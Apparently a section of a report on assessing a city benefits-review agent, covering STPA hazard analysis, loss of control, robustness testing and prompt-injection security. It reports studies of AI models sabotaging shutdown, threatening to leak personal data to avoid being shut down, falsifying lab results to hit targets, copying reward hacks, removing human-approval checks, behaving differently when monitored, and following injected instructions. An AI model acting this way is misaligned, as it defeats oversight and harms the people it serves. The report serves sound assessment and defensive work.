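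The criticism covers three controls that the profile recommends. The first is human checkpoints after a certain time without supervision or a certain number of calls to other software, but the agent may already have made the important decisions by then. The second is emergency shutdown, although the profile cites evidence that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 out of 100 tests. Stopping one agent also does not stop others to which it has delegated work. The third is permissions set in advance, but the profile describes agents whose scope changes with their objectives.

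The city's benefits agent illustrates the first objection. If a checkpoint came after every 500 actions, it could suspend dozens of payments before a caseworker looked at any of them, and switching the agent off would not restore those payments.

But the profile also contains controls that work earlier or do not need the agent's cooperation. According to PPC Land, the profile recommends checking an agent's plan before execution and requiring human approval for external communication. If an agent's reasoning is not transparent enough, the profile advises treating the agent as untrusted and confining it to a closed environment. Permissions set in advance also remain in force when the agent's plans change, as long as other software, such as the city's payment system, enforces them.

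The Stanford critic promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls, including human approval before sensitive actions. Such approval comes earlier than a checkpoint but still depends on an attentive approver, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. The objection about delegation is harder to answer. The profile recommends partial shutdowns and separate channels for agents' traffic, but it is unclear whether either can call back a task that another agent has already started.

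An assessor can check a borrowed control by finding the step in a scenario at which it would take effect. In the payslip case, a control that takes effect only after the rent is due is too late.

### Evidence that the lists are complete

There is very little evidence that any catalogue is complete, and most publishers do not claim that theirs is. OWASP calls its top-ten list a starting point. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that existing frameworks, including OWASP's separate list for language models, may miss attacks unique to agents. The Berkeley profile acknowledges that classifications of agent risks vary widely and that people often apply them inconsistently.

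Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support. This keeps speculation out of a register, but it also excludes new kinds of failure until somebody documents them. They acknowledge that their framework has not been evaluated empirically, and they report no formal evaluation of OWASP's earlier guide to agent threats either. Their examples do not match their published draft register, which contains 46 risks. The agent that builds web applications has 48 applicable risks, and the research assistant's list includes entries numbered 53 and 54, so a second assessor could not reproduce these results from the register alone.

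The catalogues agree on many dangers, including excessive permissions and errors that spread between agents. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups, because the publishers draw on one another's work. The security agencies refer readers to OWASP, and Khoo and colleagues cite OWASP's earlier guide.

There seems to be no published trial in which two teams assessed the same agent separately and compared their lists. The city could run a small one itself and estimate how many scenarios both teams missed, using a method ecologists have for estimating animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 scenarios and another finds 25, with 10 in common. If the teams worked independently and all scenarios were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 20 × 25 ÷ 10, or 50. Together the teams found 35 different scenarios, so about 15 would still be missing.

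The true number of scenarios would probably be higher, because some are harder to spot than others and two teams that use the same catalogue will tend to find and miss the same ones. It would help if one team derived its scenarios from the system's control structure instead of from a catalogue, an approach the security agencies also recommend.

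## Hazard analysis of an agent's actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for deriving risk scenarios from a system's control structure, meaning who can give commands to whom and what information each receives. Engineers use it for aircraft, cars and other complex systems. Older methods mostly cover accidents caused by parts that break, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed.

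Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and nobody could drive the cars off until tow trucks arrived. Neither the device nor the ferries had failed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI because analysts who examine only the training data or the model overlook hazards that come from interactions.

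An analyst using STPA lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. The analyst then works out what could cause each unsafe command and writes constraints to prevent it.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A loss is anything that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, which can include wasted public money as well as harm to people. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. They advise against naming single components or using words like "unsafe", which don't specify what the system has to avoid.

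For the invented benefits agent, the list could be short:

| Loss | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Someone on a low income goes without the benefit (right to social assistance) | H1: The city withholds the benefit from a person whose income is below the limit |
| Someone loses a real chance to challenge a decision (right to an effective remedy) | H2: The city stops a payment before the recipient knows the reasons and has had time to answer |
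| Someone runs up a debt to the city, or the city loses money | H3: The city pays a person whose income is above the limit |

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. H1, for example, gives the constraint that the city must not withhold the benefit from anyone whose income is below the limit. A further constraint is that if the city does withhold it, the city must notice and pay the money before the rent is due.

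In the control structure, commands go down and feedback comes up. The city's managers set rules and targets for the agent and the caseworkers. In the automatic configuration, the agent tells the payment software to suspend or resume payments, and caseworkers can reverse its decisions. The agent uses feedback from the income registers and recipients' replies to form a process model, the STPA term for its picture of the situation, including each recipient's current income.

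Drawing the structure can already reveal a flaw. For example, if complaints reach the caseworkers but not the managers, the managers cannot tell that their target for quick decisions is causing wrongful suspensions. A line from the caseworker to the agent shows only that the caseworker can send an instruction, so the analyst still has to consider what happens if the agent ignores it.

### Four ways to suspend a payment unsafely

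Whether a command such as "suspend payment" is safe depends on the situation, so the analyst has to describe the situation. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action and say the list is provably complete. The table gives an example of each for the benefits agent.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not done when needed | The agent does not suspend the payment when the recipient's income has risen above the limit | H3 |
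| Done when harmful | The agent suspends the payment while the recipient's income is below the limit | H1 |
| Done at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent suspends the payment before the recipient has received the reasons and had time to answer | H2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent keeps the payment suspended after the recipient has proved that their income is below the limit | H1 |

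Each entry describes the real situation, not what the agent believes about it. A false belief is only one possible cause of a hazardous action, and an analyst who wrote it into the entry would be less likely to look for others.

The fourth kind applies only to actions that last, such as this suspension, which continues until the agent lifts it. If the analyst treated "suspend" and "resume" as two separate commands, the same problem would be classified as resuming too late.

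The next step is to trace the causes. For the missing suspension, suppose a recipient starts a full-time job in March and the register shows the wages in May, on its normal schedule. The agent reads the register correctly, finds nothing new and keeps paying. At €600 a month, the recipient owes the city €1,200 after two months. A better constraint than suspending payments whenever income exceeds the limit is to have the agent treat any income figure older than 31 days as unknown and ask the recipient to confirm it. The income rule would not stop these payments, because the register does not yet show the new wages.

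The payslip error could cause the wrongful suspension. The register keeps both versions of a payslip because auditors need the history, and the agent adds up all the entries because some people have several jobs. Each choice is sensible, but together they cause the error. The agent must therefore not add two entries from the same employer for the same pay period, and must send such cases to a caseworker.

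A suspension can come too early because the agent assumes that the recipient has read a letter it sent. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes that its previous command worked, especially when it gets no feedback. The constraint could require the payment software to reject a suspension until 14 days after confirmed delivery of the letter.

A suspension can last too long if a recipient hands in a payslip at city hall and a clerk scans it into an archive that the agent cannot read. The constraint could be that the payment software must end every suspension after ten days unless a caseworker renews it.

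These constraints conflict. Waiting 14 days protects the recipient's chance to answer, but the city meanwhile keeps paying some people whose income is too high. Because the analyst has linked each constraint to a hazard, the conflict between H2 and H3 is easy to see, but the city still has to decide how to resolve it.

Harm can also occur when all the agent's commands are correct. Suppose the agent lifts a suspension on the 28th of the month, but the payment software had already prepared the next transfers on the 25th. The family then waits another month for its money. STPA includes a separate search for commands that other parts of the system carry out late, wrongly or not at all.

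In the confirmation configuration, the analyst goes through the same four kinds of unsafe action for the caseworker's command "confirm suspension". The agent's wrongful suspensions stay on the list because STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst cannot remove an unsafe action just because a safeguard should catch it. This seems wise given how many dangerous requests people approved in the experiments on human oversight.

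### Losing control of the agent

People control the benefits agent, which in turn controls payments. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines how human control of AI can fail. It includes a table of AI-related causes for each part of the control loop. Some causes lie in the human controller's decisions, others in the controller's understanding of the AI, the AI system itself, or the channels for commands and feedback.

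Several of these causes could easily arise in the city. Managers might know they should switch the agent off but refuse because they depend on it. If the city had laid off most of its caseworkers, stopping the agent for a week would leave more than 9,000 reviews undone. Managers might also drop a safeguard after a year without accidents, although they had only been lucky. Or they might overestimate the agent and give it cases it cannot handle.

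Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats for bomb threats. Many rows applied, and they found the table straightforward to use, but they had written it themselves, so their experience is weak evidence of how easily other people could use it. They considered only one simple control structure, in which people control a system that contains an AI, and left out interactions between several agents. They did not compare the results with those of another method, and they say that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to be complete.

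In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents at a generic AI company they reconstructed from public documents. They found that a delay in monitoring can make an otherwise valid command useless. Similarly, a checkpoint after every 500 actions would come too late to prevent the benefits agent's first suspensions. The documents also specified who could expand an AI system's deployment, but not who could reduce it. The city could have the same gap if its IT department can give the agent new powers but nobody has clear authority to take them away.

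### Constraints that software can enforce

Engineers can read a conventional controller's decision rule to see how it will act, but an agent may not follow a constraint that exists only in its instructions. *RL-STPA* (2026), which deals with controllers that learn by trial and error, notes that analysts have to reinterpret the steps of STPA when the controller is a trained neural network.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing constraints outside the agent. In its example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. Each tool works properly, but their combined use exposes private medical information.

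The hazard analysis starts with what each affected person values and reverses it to get a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely news, so another loss is a delay in telling them. The analysis then derives requirements in ordinary language from these losses, and then rules precise enough for software to check. One rule is that an email must leave out data that should be kept private from its recipient. Another is that the agent must email every attendee immediately after each change to an event.

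The rules can make software block an action, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm it. To apply the rules, the software needs labels showing, for example, which data are private and which tools can send data outside.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the tools and messages, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found a sequence in which private data leaked into an external email when the rules were absent, but found no violation once they were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. This result applies only to the model, and the software that would intercept a real agent's actions was still at the planning stage. Doshi and colleagues limit the approach to agents with narrow tasks, because it is difficult to write precise requirements for an agent that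 can do almost anything.

The benefits agent is narrow enough, but some of its four constraints are harder to enforce than others. The payment software can count 14 days before a suspension or ten days after it, whatever the agent decides. It can detect a duplicate payslip only if the register labels each entry with the employer and the pay period. The 31-day rule makes the agent ask for a recent figure, but no such rule can establish that the figure is true.

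### Can a right be a loss?

Losses in STPA can include more than injuries and broken equipment, and Doshi and colleagues count a loss of privacy as one. *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) applies the wider field of system safety to government. Rights are still harder to fit into STPA than accidents.

The law allows many interferences with rights, whereas a plane crash is always a loss. For example, the city may stop paying someone who now earns enough, provided that it follows a fair procedure. Defining the hazard as "the city interferes with a right" would therefore include lawful decisions. Adding "without justification" would exclude them, but the definition would be as vague as "unsafe", because it would not specify what the city has to avoid. H2 avoids this by mentioning reasons and time to answer, but somebody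 with legal knowledge has to decide how much time is enough before the engineers can use it.

The wording of H1 matters just as much. The catalogues and the capability method both missed the recipient in hospital. STPA finds this case because the agent suspends a payment while the recipient's income is below the limit. The cause is the city's own rule that people who do not answer lose their payment. If the city had written H1 as "withholds the benefit from a person entitled to it under the city's rules", STPA would have missed the case too, because those rules make the suspension correct.

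Discrimination is harder to analyse because it may be visible only across many decisions. Suppose the agent asks people with foreign names for extra evidence more often than others. Each request could look reasonable on its own, and an unsafe control action normally describes one command in one situation. The analyst can go up a level and examine the managers' decision to keep the agent in use, which is unsafe if one group suffers more wrongful suspensions. The managers would need outcome figures for each group, and the analyst might find that nobody collects them.

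STPA can include rights if the people who write the losses and hazards understand the law and the recipients' lives, but it cannot determine whether an interference with a right is justified.

### Using language models for the analysis

An early experiment suggests that language models are better at describing possible harms than at identifying the rights involved. *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* (Zhang, Skoric and Sileno, 2024) describes AFRIA, a program that used the long-outdated model GPT-3.5-turbo. A user described a situation, such as a company using AI to select job applicants, and listed some affected people and types of error. The model added more people, wrote a short story about how each error might affect each person, and summarised the harm.

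The researchers counted a harm as meaningful if it followed plausibly from the error, was actually harmful and affected the correct person. Among answers based on a sensible story, 93.7 per cent contained a meaningful harm. When they asked which fundamental rights were affected, the figure was only 58.2 per cent, from a much smaller sample. The model confused the right to health with the right to life, for example, and listed discrimination against job applicants as a violation of the hiring manager's rights. It also rated almost every harm as severe and likely. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The percentages measure only the quality of what the tested model wrote, not which harms it missed.

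STPA gives a model less freedom to skip things. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which ordinary code creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action. A language model has to fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply. They tried five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. On average, the models listed between 45 (GPT-4o) and 183 (Claude Sonnet 4) unsafe control actions per system. Both of those models are now old.

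The difference is so large partly because the slots depend on the control structure, which the model writes freely in an earlier step. If the model leaves out the clerk at the counter, the code creates no slots for the clerk.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself, treating the language model, the automatic checks and the human engineer as controllers. They found hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, or a report that goes out with unresolved errors. They derived 21 principles for writing an analysis and eight for running the tool, including logging every call to a model.

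In a test with 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice, such as citing invented safety standards, the 21 principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

The evidence that models can find such principles by themselves is weaker. When two strong models analysed the tool, they covered 18 of the 21 principles and all eight of the others, while a weaker pair covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. But the models had the full list in their instructions, and a principle counted as covered if a keyword search found it. Over three runs without any principles in the instructions, the weaker pair covered an average of 4.7 of the eight, more than the 3.0 it covered with the full list. The models were probably not just copying the list, since the same search found almost none of the eight in analyses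 of the emergency brake. Tetteh and colleagues also report that coverage rose sharply with the full list in an earlier experiment, but not when they repeated it.

No safety engineers independently scored the tool's output, so nobody knows how many of the 183 unsafe actions it correctly identified or how many important ones it missed.

### Cost and expert judgement

Opinions differ on whether STPA is expensive. Leveson and Thomas write that it costs much less than older methods and that, in every comparison, it found all the scenarios those methods found and many more. But they advocate the method, and the evidence they cite is mainly workshop presentations. Tetteh and colleagues call it tedious and think its cost, not its value, limits its use. Their experiments with language models cost only tens of dollars in total.

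A rough calculation for the city suggests that the analysis would take 64 hours of expert time, which is modest for a system of this size. It assumes that the agent has five kinds of command and the caseworkers have three. With four kinds of unsafe action for each command, there are 32 combinations to examine. If each combination yields two unsafe actions, and each of those has three possible causes, there are 192 scenarios to analyse, at 20 minutes each. A language model could write the first drafts, but people would still have to read them.

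They would also have to make the choices that everything else depends on. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources, and consider this normal for such methods, which make judgements easier to check but do not remove the need for them. In the city, a model given only the provider's technical documents would leave out the fact that recipients bring payslips to the counter. Counter staff should therefore help draw the control structure, and recipients should help decide what counts as a loss.

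Even a good hazard analysis does not show how often the listed events will happen. The duplicate payslip might cause a wrongful suspension every week or never. The city can find out by turning the unsafe control actions from the analysis into test cases and running the agent on them many times. It can start with a copy of the register that contains corrected payslips.

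## Robustness: whether the agent behaves as intended every time

Robustness is the degree to which an agent keeps behaving as intended across repeated runs, varied inputs and changed conditions, with no attacker present. A single run of the duplicate payslip case is weak evidence of robustness, because a language model can respond differently to identical input. The invented benefits agent might send the case to a caseworker on Monday and suspend the payment on Tuesday.

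Accuracy is the share of cases that an agent gets right. Capability is what it can do at its best, and consistency is how reliably it repeats the same result, right or wrong. Suppose two versions of the benefits agent are both 90 per cent accurate in testing. Version A fails every time on people with two employers and never on anyone else, while version B fails at random. With version A, the city can send everyone with two employers to a caseworker. It has no such remedy for version B, because it can't predict which cases will fail.

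*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this difference with a formula. For each task, it calculates (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The average over all tasks is 1 for version A and 0.64 for version B. Version A gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about everyone with two employers, so consistency alone is not enough.

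### The AI Act's measures of performance

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these three measures suit agents badly. Accuracy can only be measured against a standard for the right answer, which many agent tasks lack. Consistency has the same weakness, because assessors usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the best of the three, and it does not need a fixed standard. But the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, to be achieved through backups and fail-safe plans, so it largely leaves out agents that pursue their goals in ways nobody intended.

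The main example is Anthropic's office shop, which Claude ran at a loss. Claude once proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. No component had failed, so a backup system would not have helped. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude learned from a simulated company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they changed their minds. A capability test would not have revealed this problem, because Claude understood its task well.

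The argument applies only partly to the benefits agent. Whether someone's income is below the limit has a right answer, so the city can measure the accuracy of suspensions. It is harder to say how much evidence the agent should demand from someone with irregular earnings. Gardhouse and colleagues also accept that the Act's wording on interaction with people and other systems might support a broader reading of robustness.

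### Success once and success every time

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, usually report how often a model succeeds on one run, known as pass@1. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds, while pass^k requires all k runs to succeed. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, it will succeed at least once in five runs 99.999 per cent of the time, but in all five only 59 per cent of the time. The city needs pass^k because, unlike a programmer who can discard four bad attempts and keep the good one, it cannot discard a suspension that has already left a family without money.

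*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a family. Every family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the failure rates would be lower on ordinary questions. The models also had no tools and answered each question in one turn, so the paper tested models rather than agents.

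Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. The city should therefore test photographed payslips separately from electronic ones.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested agents built on 15 models, using 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Most agents handled broken tools and new formats well, but many did worse when only the wording changed. Even the best models were only moderately consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task. Newer models have come out since, and each benchmark used a single agent design.

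These tests are easy to adapt for the benefits office. Testers can write a recipient's explanation in ten different ways and check whether the agent treats "my boss fixed my payslip" the same as "my employer issued a corrected statement of earnings".

### Long tasks and gradual pressure

Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 82 per cent of the time, if errors are independent and it never corrects them. Agents sometimes notice their mistakes, but they can also base later steps on them.

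A long task can also lead an agent to do something it might have refused at the start. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as office assistants that could list, read and write files. In each of 157 scenarios, a simulated employee made a series of requests. In one, the employee asks for a summary of the rules for releasing an AI model, asks for a harmless change to a threshold, mentions a deadline, and then asks the agent to remove the requirement for human approval. The paper calls such requests attacks, but ordinary employees in a hurry are likely to make them too.

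Bisconti and colleagues scored the file rather than the agent's reply, since an agent can sound cautious while making a dangerous change. The agents left the file in an unsafe state in 44.4 per cent of 1,403 scored cases. The rate ranged from 20.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. For requests that weakened human control over AI systems, it was 93.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that agents may not recognise these requests as dangerous, because changing an approval rule looks like routine office work.

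Risky requests succeeded more often when they followed harmless ones than when they came first. This is only weak evidence that the gradual build-up caused the difference, because the early and late requests came from different scenarios. Each model also went through each scenario only once, so the results do not show how often the same agent would fail if it repeated a scenario.

An agent can also look safe because it does very little. In a different agent program, GPT-5.3 Codex's rate of unsafe changes fell from 23.1 to 3.8 per cent, but it also almost stopped making harmless changes. A benefits agent that never suspended a payment would pass every test for wrongful suspensions. The city therefore also has to test the agent on cases in which suspending the payment is correct.

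### Breaking a rule to reach a goal

Agents can also break a rule because it keeps them from meeting a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 models in 40 scenarios of this kind. In one, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting data errors. The rate of deliberate violations ranged from 0 to 62.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model, and was at least 25 per cent for most models. Newer models had a higher rate than their predecessors in four product families and a lower rate in five.

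Where a rule is written makes a large difference to whether an agent follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, built 97 office scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, so the right course was to stop and report. They tested 12 open models, putting the rule either in the user's instructions or in an internal document. They also compared ordinary runs with persistent ones, in which the agent was told to see the task through and got up to six reminders if it stopped early.

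| Where the rule was | Violations in ordinary runs | Violations in persistent runs |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In persistent runs with the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke it 1 per cent of the time and gpt-oss-120b almost 90 per cent. The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3 per cent of the violations in those runs, its text had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In most of a smaller sample, the agent had written the rule down. A test of whether the benefits agent can find and explain the 14-day waiting rule would therefore not show whether it will wait. The test has to give the agent a reason not to wait, such as a backlog it has been told to clear by Friday.

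The agent's written reasoning can help testers find violations. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, examined 6,743 cases in which an agent broke a rule by recommending a supplier without the required certification. The agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning in 96 per cent of these cases. In the other 4 per cent, it argued only from cost, quality or delivery, so a reviewer reading the log would have seen no sign of a violation. The models that broke the rule least often did not always mention it most reliably. The city could search the agent's logs for mentions of the waiting period, but it should also compare the dates of letters and suspensions.

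### Agents that copy one another

Some behaviour appears only when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy it. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated.

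Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked if they came early enough. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the record showed it as accepted.

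Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation: 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. Starting a new session for every review therefore seems a simple precaution for the city.

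Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all of them involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most. The effect also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Still, the benefits agent could face a similar situation if several copies share case notes. One copy might close a review without querying the income register, and the city's software might mark the review as complete because every field is filled in. Testers could put a note from such a review in the shared file and see whether the other copies start skipping the register.

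### What a clean set of test runs proves

If the city runs the benefits agent through 600 reviews and finds no wrongful suspension, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.5 per cent. This is because the chance of 600 clean runs is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, where p is the true rate per review, and that chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.5 per cent. Over the agent's 480,000 reviews a year, a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean 2,400 wrongful suspensions. The true rate could also be far lower, or even zero, but the city cannot tell which from this trial.

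A quick way to find the limit is to divide three by the number of clean runs:

| Clean runs | Highest rate they allow | Wrongful suspensions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4,800 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 2,400 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 48 |

To show that the rate is below 0.05 per cent, the city needs about 6,000 runs without a wrongful suspension. If one turned up in the first 600, the limit would rise to about 0.8 per cent, or 3,800 wrongful suspensions a year. If the city then corrected the fault, it would have a different agent and would have to start counting again. The same is true when the provider replaces the underlying model.

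### Why the true limit is probably higher

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 600 runs consist of 60 cases that the agent handled ten times each. If its failures depend entirely on the case, as with version A, the repeats add no information and the city has only 60 independent results. The limit is then 4.9 per cent, or more than 23,000 wrongful suspensions a year. If its failures are random, as with version B, all 600 runs are independent. Most agents are probably somewhere in between. Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring consistency, but the city should use as many different cases as it can to lower the limit.

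In Li and colleagues' best result, Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but these came from only 40 scenarios, each in two versions. They therefore counted scenarios instead of runs and, with a slightly stricter formula, got an upper limit of 8.81 per cent on the violation rate. Treating all 80 runs as independent would have given 4.5 per cent. They add that their benchmark cannot estimate how often agents will misbehave in real use, because its situations were chosen to encourage misbehaviour.

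The second assumption is that the test cases resemble the real ones. The cases derived from the hazard analysis do not, because the analyst designed them to cause trouble. They are good for finding faults, but the city needs a random sample of actual reviews to estimate how often faults occur. Even a large sample provides little evidence about rare situations. Something that happens once in 2,000 reviews, such as a recipient being in hospital when a letter arrives, would occur about three times in 6,000 runs. Conditions also change after the test. If the tax office altered the format of its register, thousands of reviews could go wrong in the same week.

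The person or software checking the runs also has to recognise a wrongful suspension. If the checker misses one in five, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or 3,000 a year, even when 600 runs appear clean. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that results for agents can change with the judge, the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty. The answer key may also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in its customer service benchmark because the other 24 contained errors.

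More test runs cannot show how the agent behaves in real use if it behaves differently in tests. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents may follow instructions when they expect monitoring and act differently when they do not. The agent could recognise a test if the invented family has a rent of exactly €1,000 and an employer called Test Ltd. A result with no unwanted behaviour would then apply only to reviews that look like tests.

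The city could reduce several of these problems by letting the agent work on live cases while the payment software ignores its suspensions. Caseworkers would still make the decisions and would check every suspension the agent proposed. At 40,000 reviews a month, the agent would complete 6,000 in less than a week, nearly all from different people. But nobody would receive the agent's letters, so this trial could not show how it treats people who object. Few people would try to deceive the agent either, since they would have little to gain until its decisions counted.

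## Security: whether the agent can be turned against its purpose

Security is the degree to which an agent keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it do otherwise. Robustness depends on how often the agent fails in ordinary use, but an attacker can look for cases where it fails and use only those. Suppose the invented benefits agent misreads a payslip layout that normally appears in 48 reviews a year. Someone who discovers this can use the layout whenever they like, so a low error rate in a random sample is weak evidence of security.

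### Why agents are exposed

Much of the research on agent security concerns indirect prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The first entry on OWASP's list, an attacker changing the agent's goal, covers these attacks.

*AutoPI* (2026) explains that a model should follow its developer's instructions and its user's request, and treat everything else it reads as information. A well-built conventional program keeps the contents of a form separate from its own commands, but a model receives all of this as text and has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

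The benefits agent reads documents from 40,000 people whom the city has no particular reason to trust. It also holds credentials for the income registers and the payment software, so an attacker who can steer the agent does not have to break into those systems. If the agent keeps notes between reviews, one false note can affect many later cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

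### How testers measure security

A test scenario needs an ordinary task, a place where the attacker's text will appear, a goal for the attacker and a way to tell whether the attack succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 such scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, software checked what the agent had done, and a language model checked whether its reply revealed the attack, because users often see only the reply.

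Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Dziemian and colleagues divided the number of successes by the number of attempts. Others count a task as broken if any of many attempts succeeds, which can give a much higher figure for the same agent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also measures usefulness under attack, which is how often the agent still completes the user's task when hostile text is present. A benefits agent that rejected every uploaded document would resist every forged payslip, but it would also prevent applicants from proving their income.

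AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench were well-known tests in 2024 and 2025. According to *AutoPI*, early benchmarks used a small set of attacks written in advance, and most published attack success rates still come from fixed sets. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) found that fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeed on at most 2.2 per cent of first tries against seven models. When the attacker's goal was closer to the user's task, the rate was as high as 16.4 per cent. The benefits agent might therefore refuse an attacker's instruction to pay a stranger but follow one to make a small change to an income figure.

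An adaptive attacker revises the attack after each failure. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections, mostly from live websites, and built a program that tried each one on an agent, examined why it had failed and rewrote it. Anthropic used an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 programming scenarios used in the test and made 200 attempts at each.

| Test | Attacker | Success rate |
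|---|---|---|
| *On Task, Off Track* | Fixed attacks in AgentDojo, first try | 0–2.2% of test cases |
| Dziemian and colleagues | People revising their attacks | 0.5–8.5% of attempts |
| Chen and colleagues | Original attacks, one try | 0.49–4.00% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | Revised attacks, up to 64 tries | 30.66–95.41% of tasks |
| Anthropic | Trained attacker, safeguards on | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios |
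| Anthropic | Stronger trained attacker, same safeguards | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |

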